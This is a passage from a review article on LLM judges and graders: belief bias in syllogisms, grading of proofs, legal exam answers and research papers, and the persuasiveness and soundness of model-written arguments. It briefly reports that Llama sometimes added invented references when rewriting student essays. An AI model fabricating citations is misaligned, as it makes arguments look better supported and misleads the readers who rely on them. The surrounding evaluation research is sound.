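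GPT-5-chat compared two texts instead of scoring one, but that is probably not the main reason for the conflict with Zahraei's findings. Haiku also compared two sides, and its verdicts favoured the writers' beliefs. In Zahraei's debates, the judges saw both speeches and still scored the acceptable side higher.

The question put to the judge may matter more. Haiku had to say which position was right, while GPT-5-chat had to say which argument was clearer or had more evidence, which gives a judge less reason to consider the conclusion. Yet Zahraei's judges favoured conclusions they accepted even when told to rate only the rhetoric, so a narrower question does not always prevent this bias. The Haiku and GPT-5-chat studies also used different judges and topics. A direct test would first establish a judge's own position, then ask it the same question about the same arguments, presented once singly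 and once in pairs.

### Syllogisms, where validity is exact

It is often debatable whether an argument supports its conclusion, but a syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises, is either valid or not. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example:

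> All things with an engine need oil. Cars need oil. So cars have engines.

All three statements are broadly true, but the argument is invalid. The first premise places things with engines among the things that need oil. The second places cars there too, without saying that they are among the things with engines. Replacing one word makes the flaw obvious:

> All things with an engine need oil. Bicycles need oil. So bicycles have engines.

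The form is the same and the premises are still true, but the conclusion is false, so arguments of this form don't guarantee their conclusions. The opposite case is "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk." Its conclusion is false but follows from the premises. A reasoner with belief bias tends to accept the argument about cars and reject the one about whales. Psychologists have studied this bias in people since at least 1983.

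*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on 1,280 syllogisms with true or false conclusions. The table shows the percentage of syllogisms that Qwen 2.5 32B classified correctly.

| Syllogism | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
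| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

Their measure, the content effect, averages the advantage that a true conclusion gives among valid syllogisms and the advantage that a false one gives among invalid syllogisms. For immediate answers it is

½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 percentage points

With step-by-step reasoning it falls to about 9.5 points. For Qwen3 14B, a newer model, it falls from 21 points to less than 2.

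Bertolazzi and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activations when it answered "valid" and when it answered "invalid", and took the difference as a direction for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from the model's verdicts on whether single statements were true. The two directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations could flip a verdict on validity. But the directions were about as similar when the model reasoned step by step, so their similarity doesn't explain why step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

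Poddar and colleagues reported a smaller bias, 10.8 points on average across 14 models and less than 2 points in the four most accurate. They measured it by subtracting accuracy on syllogisms where validity and believability conflict from accuracy on those where the two match. However, half of their 160 syllogisms use nonsense words, and they counted the nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. By their totals, 64 of the 82 matching syllogisms are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones are. A model that rejected every syllogism would therefore score 78 per cent on the matching ones and 26 per cent on the conflicting ones, which this measure would count as a bias of 52 points.

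This seems to account for most of the largest figure in the study, 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, because that model accepted only 16 per cent of the valid syllogisms. It may also explain the negative figure for Gemma 3 27B (−13.7), which accepted 93 per cent. The small bias figures for the best models are more reliable, since a model that gets nearly everything right has no strong tendency to accept or reject.

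Bertolazzi's measure does not have this flaw, because a model that rejects everything gets a content effect of 0. A 2026 competition run by SemEval, which sets shared tasks for language researchers, asked entrants to judge validity regardless of plausibility. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper on one entry, reports that the competition's 960 syllogisms were balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper on another entry, still found a high content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B. It also warns that with few test items, the competition's score can heavily penalise an accurate system for what may be noise.

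### Separating fluency from agreement

A test of fluency can be balanced in the same way. Suppose a judge gives 1 extra point for polish, 2 for support and 3 for a conclusion it accepts, and that it accepts the lower speed limit. If the polished thin letter argues for 30 kilometres an hour and the rough supported letter for 50, the polished letter wins by

1 − 2 + 3 = 2 points

An experimenter who ran only this comparison would conclude that the judge prefers fluency to support. With the conclusions swapped, the polished letter's margin is 1 − 2 − 3 = −4, so it loses by 4 points. The average of the two margins is −1, which is the polish effect minus the support effect. Half the difference between them is 3, which is the effect of agreement. Reporting both margins as well as the average is best, because real effects may not simply add. For instance, a judge might examine the evidence closely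 only when it rejects the conclusion.

A simpler method is to have every text argue for the same conclusion, as the four letters to the council do. The fallacy test that Lukassen and colleagues reran also did this, so its judges could not have detected the broken reasoning by checking the conclusion. On JudgeBench, by contrast, a judge that can solve the problem may pick the correct answer without following either argument.

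Using the same conclusion for every argument can still hide the effects of polish and support if the judge already strongly accepts that conclusion. When a sentence about bleach scores 6 out of 7 without any argument, even an excellent argument can add only 1 point. Conclusions on which the judge has no firm view leave more room for scores to rise.

Researchers can also choose human judges with different beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) did this for disputed claims about COVID-19 and the climate, using some judges with mainstream beliefs and others who were sceptical. Fine-tuning like that in the Anvik experiment could produce model judges with opposite beliefs, which could then mark the same polished and rough texts.

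## Model grades compared with expert grades of proofs, legal answers, papers and essays

Experts regularly grade the reasoning in proofs, exam answers and research papers, and their grades are a better standard of soundness than a crowdworker's overall impression. Researchers can give the same texts to an LLM judge and see where its grades differ. If the judge grades a poorly supported text higher than the expert did, the text's fluency may be the reason, but the judge may also be lenient with every text or lack the expertise to find the error.

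Leniency is easy to mistake for a preference for polish. In the example of the four letters to the council, the first judge gave the polished letters 6 and 5 and the rough ones 4 and 2. A more lenient judge might add 2 points to each mark, giving 8, 7, 6 and 4. The polished but thin letter's 7 looks generous, but the gaps between the letters are the same, so polish adds no more to a mark than before. A judge with a stronger preference for polish would raise only the polished letters. If a test contains only polished texts, both judges give the same high marks and nobody can tell them apart. Many comparisons with experts have this problem because they use only texts that models wrote.

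### Proofs

Proofs have the clearest standard, since each step either follows or does not. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school-level competitions. Thirteen experts marked the proofs correct or incorrect. All the experts had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

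LLM judges then gave verdicts on 292 of the proofs, of which 36 per cent were correct. GPT-5 matched the expert's verdict on 89.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 on 61.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a judge that rejected every proof, which would have matched the expert on 64 per cent.

A confident tone was almost no guide to whether a proof in this corpus was correct. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those. A judge that accepted every proof presented as complete would have been right in little more than a third of cases. GPT-5's grades must have depended on something other than tone, most likely the mathematics.

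When two experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. Individual experts are more reliable than this suggests, because a disagreement requires only one of them to be wrong. If each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which equals 0.904 when p is about 0.05. The same correction helps GPT-5. If it is right with probability a, it matches a fallible expert's verdict with probability

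0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

Setting this equal to 0.893 gives an a of about 0.94, close to the experts' 0.95.

This calculation assumes that models and experts make grading mistakes independently. Most disagreements between experts arose because one of them had overlooked an error. If models tend to overlook the same errors, these shared mistakes raise agreement between models and experts, just as a shared bias does.

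Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, report correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between human grades and those of an automatic grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader marked solutions by 14 models to the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic and 30 advanced. The correlations compare each model's average score, not the grades of individual proofs, and averaging removes much of the random error. If a grader is typically off by 2 points on a proof, in either direction at random, its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by 2/√30, or about 0.37.

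A correlation also doesn't measure leniency, because adding a point to every proof's grade would leave it unchanged. Experts gave most models less than 25 per cent of the available points on the advanced problems and the best model 65.7 per cent, so one or two strong models may account for much of the 0.93 correlation. Across 170 systems that Google DeepMind developed internally, the correlation was 0.87.

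Grades for single proofs were much less accurate. Luong and colleagues also asked models to give each of 1,000 solutions one of four grades, without a reference solution. The solutions were split roughly evenly among the grades, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right grade for 54.0 per cent of solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3 per cent. On IMO-ProofBench, the automatic grader sometimes missed a high-level logical error and sometimes marked down a correct solution for being unconventional.

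### Neat proofs with false claims

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) compared an automatic grader's scores with experts' scores to find out what kind of proof the grader scores wrongly. Their dataset, ProofBench (separate from IMO-ProofBench), contains 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which experts scored from 0 to 7. Their grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five scores from o3, which receives a reference solution and a marking scheme with each proof.

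The researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five scores were 2 or more points from the expert's. They call one type of error "appearance-of-completeness", where the proof has the sections, lemmas and final condition that a grader would expect from the marking scheme, but its central claim is false. For example, ProofGrader gave too high a score to o3's solution to the second problem of the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad (APMO). Several of the solution's manipulations are correct, but it then rewrites a key condition incorrectly and so wrongly claims that a whole range of values always satisfies the constraint.

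In a related error, the grader accepted an impressive method without checking that it applied. Gemini tried to solve a 2023 APMO problem with an elaborate argument that assigns heights to paths. The argument works only if the paths do not cross, which Gemini never verified. Ma and colleagues say that ProofGrader tends to reward the overall structure and technical vocabulary of such proofs, which are aspects of polish.

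However, ProofGrader graded 12.2 per cent of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8 per cent more than a point too high. The proofs all came from models that write fluently, so a grader with a simple bias towards polish should have made most of its errors by grading too high.

ProofGrader could still be biased towards tidy proofs, since some of the proofs it underrated were untidy. In one, DeepSeek-R1 started with incorrect equations, then began again and produced a valid argument. Experts graded the final argument, while ProofGrader penalised the false start. In another, o3 mislabelled a point in an otherwise valid geometric proof, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unproven. A grader that preferred tidy proofs would overrate tidy but wrong ones and underrate untidy but correct ones, and these errors could offset each other. The error rates are therefore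 stronger evidence against general leniency than against a preference for polish. Testing for that preference would require separate ratings of each proof's presentation.

How leniently models grade also depends on whether they have a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, all six models that Ma and colleagues tested as graders gave scores that were too high on average. The table shows the five that also judged the Open Proof Corpus, again without a reference solution.

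| Judge | Correct verdicts, Open Proof Corpus (per cent) | Average overrating, ProofBench (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 1.50 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 1.57 |
| o3 | 83.1 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9 | 2.58 |

The sixth, GPT-4o, overrated proofs by 2.61 points. Less lenient models were not always more accurate, as o3 was the least lenient of the five but only fourth in accuracy.

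Some of this overrating could come from uncertainty, because an unsure grader tends to give scores near the middle of the scale, and a proof that deserves 0 can only be overrated. The average expert score was about 2.4, so a grader that couldn't judge the proofs and gave each one 3.5 would overrate them by about 1.1 points on average, slightly more than GPT-5 or o3 did. Uncertainty would also explain why o3 without the extra material gave weak proofs about 1.7 points too many, but gave strong proofs about 0.8 points less than it did with the material. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o overrated proofs by far more than 1.1 points, so they were probably lenient as well.

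Ma and colleagues found a clearer sign that polish affected scores in the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the material differed most, by at least 4 points. They found that 80 per cent of these proofs combined sophisticated presentation with basic logical errors. One was o3's own proof for a problem in the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Without the material, o3 labelled the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points, but with the material it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

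The 80 per cent figure lacks a comparison with the proofs on which the two scores agreed. The same description might fit a large share of those too, because most proofs in the dataset are flawed and reasoning models often present their proofs in a sophisticated way. Missing knowledge also contributes to the overrating. Without the material, o3 overrated proofs by an average of 1.4 points on problems it could not solve well itself. As on JudgeBench, a grader that cannot solve the problem may rely on presentation instead.

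Models also had particular difficulty with their own proofs. On the Open Proof Corpus, o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9 per cent of its own proofs, compared with 83.1 per cent of the whole test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own work, but Qwen3 235B was not. A model that misjudges its own proofs is not necessarily favouring wording similar to its own. On ProofBench, where the graders had the extra material, Gemini overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points, but o3 underrated its own by 0.37. A model may instead be repeating a mistake it made when writing the proof.

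### A Polish exam and a very generous examiner

A legal judgment is harder to check than a proof, but experts can assess whether it identifies the right issue, cites provisions that exist and applies them to the facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model drafted a judgment on the same case. The official committee gave up to 90 points for substance and 10 for language. To pass, a judgment needed at least 50 points and no fundamental errors.

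GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then marked the same three judgments. Its prompt contained a list of the correct findings in the case and marking criteria based on the committee's.

| Writer | Committee: substance | Committee: language | Committee: total | GPT-4o: substance | GPT-4o: language | GPT-4o: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
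| Bielik 11B (a Polish open model) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 77 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o's grades would have passed them comfortably. The grades differed most on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave each judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. Among other errors, GPT-4.1's judgment addressed a problem that did not arise in the case and cited unrelated rulings to support its reasoning.

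The committee found GPT-4.1's judgment well presented. One judge remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Karp and colleagues report that the judgment at first seemed valid to the committee, but its members changed their minds when they checked the reasoning. Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o focused on surface features and overvalued style.

Bielik's result counts against this explanation. The committee found Bielik's judgment too brief to understand and gave it no points for legal terminology. If GPT-4o had been rewarding polish, it should have given this text a much lower mark than the others. But it overrated Bielik's text by 77 points, GPT-4.1's by 51 and Claude's by 60, and gave Bielik's 4 out of 5 for terminology. GPT-4o seems to have been lenient with all three texts and hardly able to tell them apart, even by the quality of their language. This fits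 the results on ProofBench, where GPT-4o was the most lenient of the six graders.

GPT-4o was given the correct findings, so missing knowledge is also a weaker explanation than usual. For example, the findings included the Chamber president's power to reduce the panel to one member, and the committee criticised GPT-4.1's judgment for naming a larger panel. A list of findings may still not be enough for a grader that cannot distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

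Three texts can support only limited conclusions. GPT-4o did not mark any human candidate's judgment in the study, so it is unclear whether it would have given a sound judgment 98 points or another 88. If it had given 98, GPT-4o might still be useful with a much higher pass mark. The committee also knew that models had written the texts, because legal restrictions ruled out a blind test. Its members said this did not affect their marks because the errors were so serious.

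### When experts disagree about an omission

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 LLM judges, mostly from 2026, grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale from 0 to 10. Four students and Claude Opus 4.6 had each answered three questions. Every grader received the question, the official grading rules, a correct answer and the text to be graded.

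The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several graders at once. On 12 of the 15 answers, alpha was 0.73 for the three examiners and 0.79 for three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). On all 15, the examiners' alpha fell to 0.36 and the models' to 0.77.

Those three answers concerned the authority of company directors. Each reached the correct conclusion but cited only a general rule, leaving out the exception for people who acted in good faith, which decided the case. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns at most 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules do not specify which category applies when the decisive provision is missing.

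| Grader | Average score on the three answers |
|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1.3 |
| Examiner B | 6.7 |
| Examiner C | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.0 |

Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with an average of 2.3, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5.

Whether the models look lenient depends on the choice of expert. The three leading models would have looked more than 4 points too generous on these answers if examiner A had been the only expert, and about a point too strict if it had been examiner C. Examiner A's reading is closer to a strict standard of cogency, because the conclusion is right but depends on a missing premise. However, the other two examiners are equally qualified, and the rules permit both readings.

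The models' scores can be explained without assuming that they lacked knowledge or favoured polish. The three leading models mentioned the missing provision in all nine of their explanations, so they gave partial credit despite identifying the omission. GPT-5.4 Mini gave higher scores, from 7.5 to 8, and its explanations typically described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete but the conclusion as correct. This preference for correct conclusions over good support could affect a badly written answer as easily as a polished one. This finding comes from only three answers to one question, so other legal questions could produce a different pattern.

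### Research papers

Experts often disagree about whether a research paper deserves acceptance, and a reviewer usually cannot check whether the reported experiments were run. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews of 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with reviews of 100 model-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 came up with the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the papers. The study's current version uses three reviewer models from 2026, which score papers from 1 to 10.

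| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, model papers | Human papers accepted (per cent) | Model papers accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47 | 71 |

The scores differ by only 0.14 to 0.33 points, but many papers scored close to the threshold of 6, so the acceptance rates differ considerably. General leniency cannot explain these differences, because a lenient reviewer would raise both groups' scores.

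The experimental results in the model-written papers were invented, a serious weakness that the reviewers could not see. A model predicted the results because running the experiments would have been too expensive. To prevent exaggerated claims, the researchers did not let the predicted improvements exceed those in the matching human papers.

For comparison, 13 people with graduate training in computer science judged the 15 pairs in which the models had most favoured the model-written paper. They did not know who had written which. In 30 verdicts, they preferred the human-written paper 17 times and the model-written paper 10 times, with 3 ties. Li and colleagues see this as a mismatch between model and human reviewers. But if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about one time in four. The models' preferences in these pairs were also the most extreme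 of 100, and part of such a difference is usually noise. The human verdicts suggest that the models' strong preference for these papers was unwarranted, but they don't suggest that people generally prefer human-written papers.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of polish more directly by having a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph, keeping content such as the reported results. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had rewritten 40 per cent of the text. This increase is about as large as the score differences between human and model papers, so better or more familiar prose could account for much of those differences. But rewriting can also make an unclear method understandable, which reviewers have good reason to value. Experts did not score the rewritten papers, so nobody knows whether they would also have given them higher scores.

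The researchers also compared the papers' style. The model-written papers were shorter, so greater length does not explain their higher scores. They also had a more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of distinct words. But this share tends to fall as a text gets longer and repeats common words, so some of the difference may come from length alone. The model-written papers were harder to read by a standard readability formula.

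Subject matter also affected scores. Li and colleagues matched papers that expose the risks or failures of AI models with papers that propose new methods and that human reviewers had scored the same. The three models scored the papers on risks and failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. This gap is larger than the effect of rewriting and seems to have little to do with polish. It may reflect a preference for positive findings, which Li and colleagues suspect comes from how developers train models.

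*BadScientist* (2025) found that model reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance.

### Essays

School and admissions essays have the least clear standard of soundness, partly because their marks are supposed to reward good writing. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 4 out of 10 for argument and 9 out of 10 for language, while a model gives it 7 and 6. Both totals are 13, although the model marked the argument 3 points higher. In another essay, the totals might differ only because the teacher and the model marked the spelling differently. The correlation between total marks, whether high or low, therefore cannot show whether a model favours polish. Researchers would need experts to mark the argument separately.

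Human graders may also react to signs that a model helped to write an essay. In a 2026 study of admissions essays, using AI raised the measured quality of the writing but counted against the applicants. If readers mark down essays because they suspect AI use, their grades will be lower than an LLM judge's even if the judge does not favour polish. Blind grading reduces this problem. The Thai examiners did not know that eight of the 50 candidates in the mock exam were models, and gave the models an average of 13.1 points out of 30, compared with 12.0 for the 42 human candidates.

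## The arguments that models write

Models also write arguments, which might be persuasive at the expense of sound reasoning. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (August 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing this. It ranks 13 people and nine versions of language models in two ways: by how persuasive readers found them and by how well they did in a formal debating game.

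### A debate with rules

The game runs on a platform called PERSUASIO and follows a theory of persuasion dialogues that Henry Prakken set out in 2006. Every sentence in a debate counts as one of six moves. In a debate about the speed limit, they might look like this:

| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The limit should be 30. |
| Why | Why would that make the streets safer? |
| Since | It would, since crashes on Mill Street fell from 14 to 6. |
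| Question | What do you make of the figures for Church Street? |
| Concede | I accept that the limit should be 30. |
| Retract | I no longer say that the limit should stay at 50. |

The rules limit how a debater can reply to each move. For example, a debater who is asked "why" can give a reason or withdraw the claim. The platform keeps a list of the statements each side is committed to. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts their own. In the example, someone defending the limit of 50 would lose the debate by making either of the last two moves. If nobody had won after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part, the debate ended in a draw, which counted as half a win for each side.

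All 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. The people were computer science undergraduates. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the model on its own, a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and the same team with a database of political arguments.

Crowdworkers read excerpts from two debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. Seven workers judged each of 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to produce one ranking from these judgements and another, which they call the logical ranking, from the debate results.

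### Two rankings of the same debaters

The models took the first nine places in the crowd's ranking, but a person came first in the ranking for logic. These rankings only partly support the researchers' conclusion that models dominate in perceived persuasiveness but do much worse on logic, while humans show the opposite pattern.

| | Crowd ranking | Logical ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the top five | 5 | 4 |
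| Models in the top ten | 9 | 5 |
| Average rank of the models | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Average rank of the people | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| Pairings of a model with a person in which the model ranks higher | 117 of 117 | 90 of 117 |

The models' lead is smaller in the logical ranking, but they still do better than people on average. (The paper's text puts six people in the logical top ten, but its table has five.)

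There is better evidence that the two rankings measure different things. They order 38 per cent of all pairs of debaters differently, compared with about 50 per cent for two unrelated rankings. This modest agreement comes largely from the models doing better than the people in both. Among the nine models alone, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is about −0.37, and among the 13 people it is about 0.04. The two models that the crowd found most persuasive came last of the nine in the logical ranking, and the two people it found most persuasive finished 20th and 21st out of all 22 debaters. Impressing readers and winning the game therefore seem to be different skills for people as well as for models.

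The two models that the crowd ranked highest were both teams of agents with the database. One agent chose the team's opening claim for its tone, clarity, emotional impact, word choice and call to action. Most of these are criteria of effectiveness, so it isn't surprising that such teams did better with readers than in the game.

### Who decides that a debater has lost

The logical ranking's main weakness is that each model decides for itself whether it has conceded. A model can therefore lose to a worse argument because it readily grants good points, and it cannot lose if it never concedes. The prompt for the teams of agents listed conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which may have made the agents less likely to concede. The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they concede and that a neutral adjudicator might reach different results.

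When a person took part in a debate, GPT-4o classified the moves. In a test on 60 sentences, its macro-F1 was only a little above 0.6, mainly because it confused "why" moves with "question" moves. This confusion would rarely decide the outcome of a debate, but a debate could end if GPT-4o mistook a polite remark for a concession.

The game also does not check whether a reason is true, relevant or sufficient. A debater could answer every "why" with an invented statistic and still win. The game is therefore a better test of whether debaters can defend a position consistently under questioning, which is part of reasonableness, than of cogency.

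There is also little data on the people. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between two models and only 36 were between a person and a model. By these totals, each person took part in fewer than five debates on average, and each model in 36. Mistral Medium on its own came second in the logical ranking but never debated a person. But dropping all three Mistral versions would not reverse the result. If the others stayed in the same order, the remaining models would have an average rank of 7.2 out of 19, and the people 11.3.

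The researchers ran no significance tests. If the 22 places in the logical ranking were assigned at random, the average ranks of models and people would differ as much as they do about 4 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the evidence, because the nine versions come from only three models and are not independent. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign that the models argued less well than these students, on a measure that gives little evidence of cogency.

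The crowd's ranking is based on far more data, with 42 judgements for every pair of debaters. The researchers attribute the models' success with readers to fluency, clear structure and confident framing, but nobody rated these qualities separately. The models may also have given more reasons. Their opponents in this comparison were students typing under a time limit, some of whom said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions.

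### Persuading people and recognising premises

A writer who doesn't recognise when a claim has support is unlikely to support claims reliably. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) tested both persuasion and the recognition of premises on the same 51 debates. In 38 of them, a person debated a model on a topic they chose, preferably one they felt strongly about. Most of these people faced GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to follow the rules of a formal dialogue. Eleven per cent of them said the debate had changed their mind.

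Five professional annotators then rated the arguments. They judged whether each argument gave reasons, and whether those reasons were consistent, relevant and made the conclusion more likely, which is close to rating cogency. They also scored each argument's strength and named a winner. They agreed much more on the ratings of the arguments (average kappa 0.86) than on the winner (0.41).

Four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same debates. Their agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to about 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The annotators usually judged that an argument gave reasons, while the models most often rated it as giving none. On average, the models chose the debater they had given more points as the winner in only 55 per cent of debates, compared with 73 per cent for the annotators.

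In the version published in July 2026, de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models' comprehension is disconnected from their skill in dialogue. But one set of models debated and another rated the debates, so the study cannot show that any one model argued well without recognising premises. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

The errors are not clear evidence of a preference for fluent prose either. A judge that mistook fluency for support should have credited arguments with reasons they did not give, but these judges missed reasons that were there. However, they named the second speaker the winner in 62 per cent of debates, compared with 37 per cent for the annotators. The second speaker was usually a model, so the judges may have preferred its prose. They may also have preferred whoever spoke second, or been reluctant to call a draw, which the annotators did in 24 per cent of debates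 and the judges almost never did.

In one part of the study, de Wynter and Yuan turned the debates into audio with two similar voices, to reduce the influence of the writing, and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who did not know that AI was involved reported a change of belief 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent in the two groups that knew. All three groups heard the same words, so neither polish nor support can explain the difference. If it holds in larger samples, it must come from the listeners' view of the speaker. Readers may therefore find a model's arguments more credible when they think a person wrote them.

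### Older models and their fallacies

Models did not always write more persuasively than people. In *Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024), GPT-3.5 and two other models replied to posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, using evidence that the researchers supplied from news articles and Wikipedia. Crowdworkers rated GPT-3.5's replies above the other models' for grammar, logic, relevance and overall effectiveness. But another group compared them with replies by Reddit users and preferred the human ones. The human replies were less polite and more specific, and made fewer claims.

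This seems to conflict with the PERSUASIO result, but the two studies used different models and compared them with different kinds of human arguments. Reddit users chose which posts to answer, and the study drew on a collection of replies that had won their discussions. The students in PERSUASIO argued for positions that the researchers had assigned.

Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, asked models for short arguments on 100 topics and counted the fallacies that GPT-4 found in them. They then repeated the request with a definition of fallacies, two examples and an instruction to avoid fallacies.

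| Model | Fallacious arguments (per cent) | With the warning (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 21 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 18 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 | 21 |

The warning removed more than half of the fallacies from the two weaker models, so the models could avoid many of these errors when told to. Mouchel and colleagues reduced fallacies through training, using pairs of sound and fallacious arguments and an extra penalty for failing to identify the type of fallacy. Llama 2's fallacy rate was 34.5 per cent after ordinary training on example arguments and 17 per cent after this method. On topics from a different source, the rate fell by less, from 58 to 45 per cent.

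These rates are hard to interpret because there is no human rate to compare them with. Mouchel and colleagues assumed that the human-written arguments in their training data contained no fallacies, and did not check them in the same way. The arguments in that data are about 5 to 20 words long, which leaves little room for evidence. Most of the fallacies that GPT-4 found in the trained models' arguments were faulty generalisations, a label that a strict reader could apply to almost any one-sentence argument with a broad conclusion. A panel of crowdworkers usually agreed with GPT-4's labels, but they saw each label before judging it.

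### What a model changes when it improves an argument

A model asked to improve an argument could add missing evidence, remove a bad premise or just tidy the prose. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had models rewrite student essays and very short arguments, then measured what had changed. The essays became about 5 to 37 per cent shorter on average, while the very short arguments grew by about 40 per cent. The models used longer words and often merged sentences, but seldom added or deleted whole sentences.

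The rewritten essays also had fewer sentences that a classifier labelled as premises. This may be because the models cut support, but Llama 3.1 70B, the model that the researchers studied most closely, may have merged sentences instead.

| Texts | Merges per text | Change in premise sentences per text |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, first draft | 5.51 | −4.88 |
| Essays, second draft | 6.76 | −6.55 |
| Essays, third draft | 7.78 | −8.90 |
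| Other student essays | 3.11 | −2.54 |
| Very short arguments | 0.47 | −0.11 |

The classifier gives each sentence one label. If a model joins "Crashes fell on Mill Street" to "They hardly changed on Church Street", two premise sentences become one, but the evidence is the same. The number of premises fell by about the number of merges, so the models may have removed very little support.

Llama's revisions don't seem to have added much to the essays. Huber and Niklaus compared some of the texts by hand and found that Llama did not appear to check the quality of the logic. One student had written that GPS trackers can confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. The student never properly explained this doubtful claim, and Llama neither explained nor removed it. When an essay cited references, Llama sometimes added invented ones.

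In a blind comparison, two reviewers preferred the rewritten text 79 per cent of the time. The models that scored the texts for persuasiveness and coherence also usually rated the rewrites higher. Huber and Niklaus infer that argument quality improved, though they note that they did not assess logical soundness. The evidence fits a simpler description, that the models polished the writing and left the reasoning mostly unchanged. The invented references are an exception, because they make an argument look better supported than it is. They can also confound experiments that use models to produce matched rewrites, since a judge that prefers the new version may be responding to the apparent evidence.

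### Large numbers of facts

Polished writing may not be the main reason people find models persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiments so far in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after the model tried to persuade them. Each model received one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving facts and evidence.

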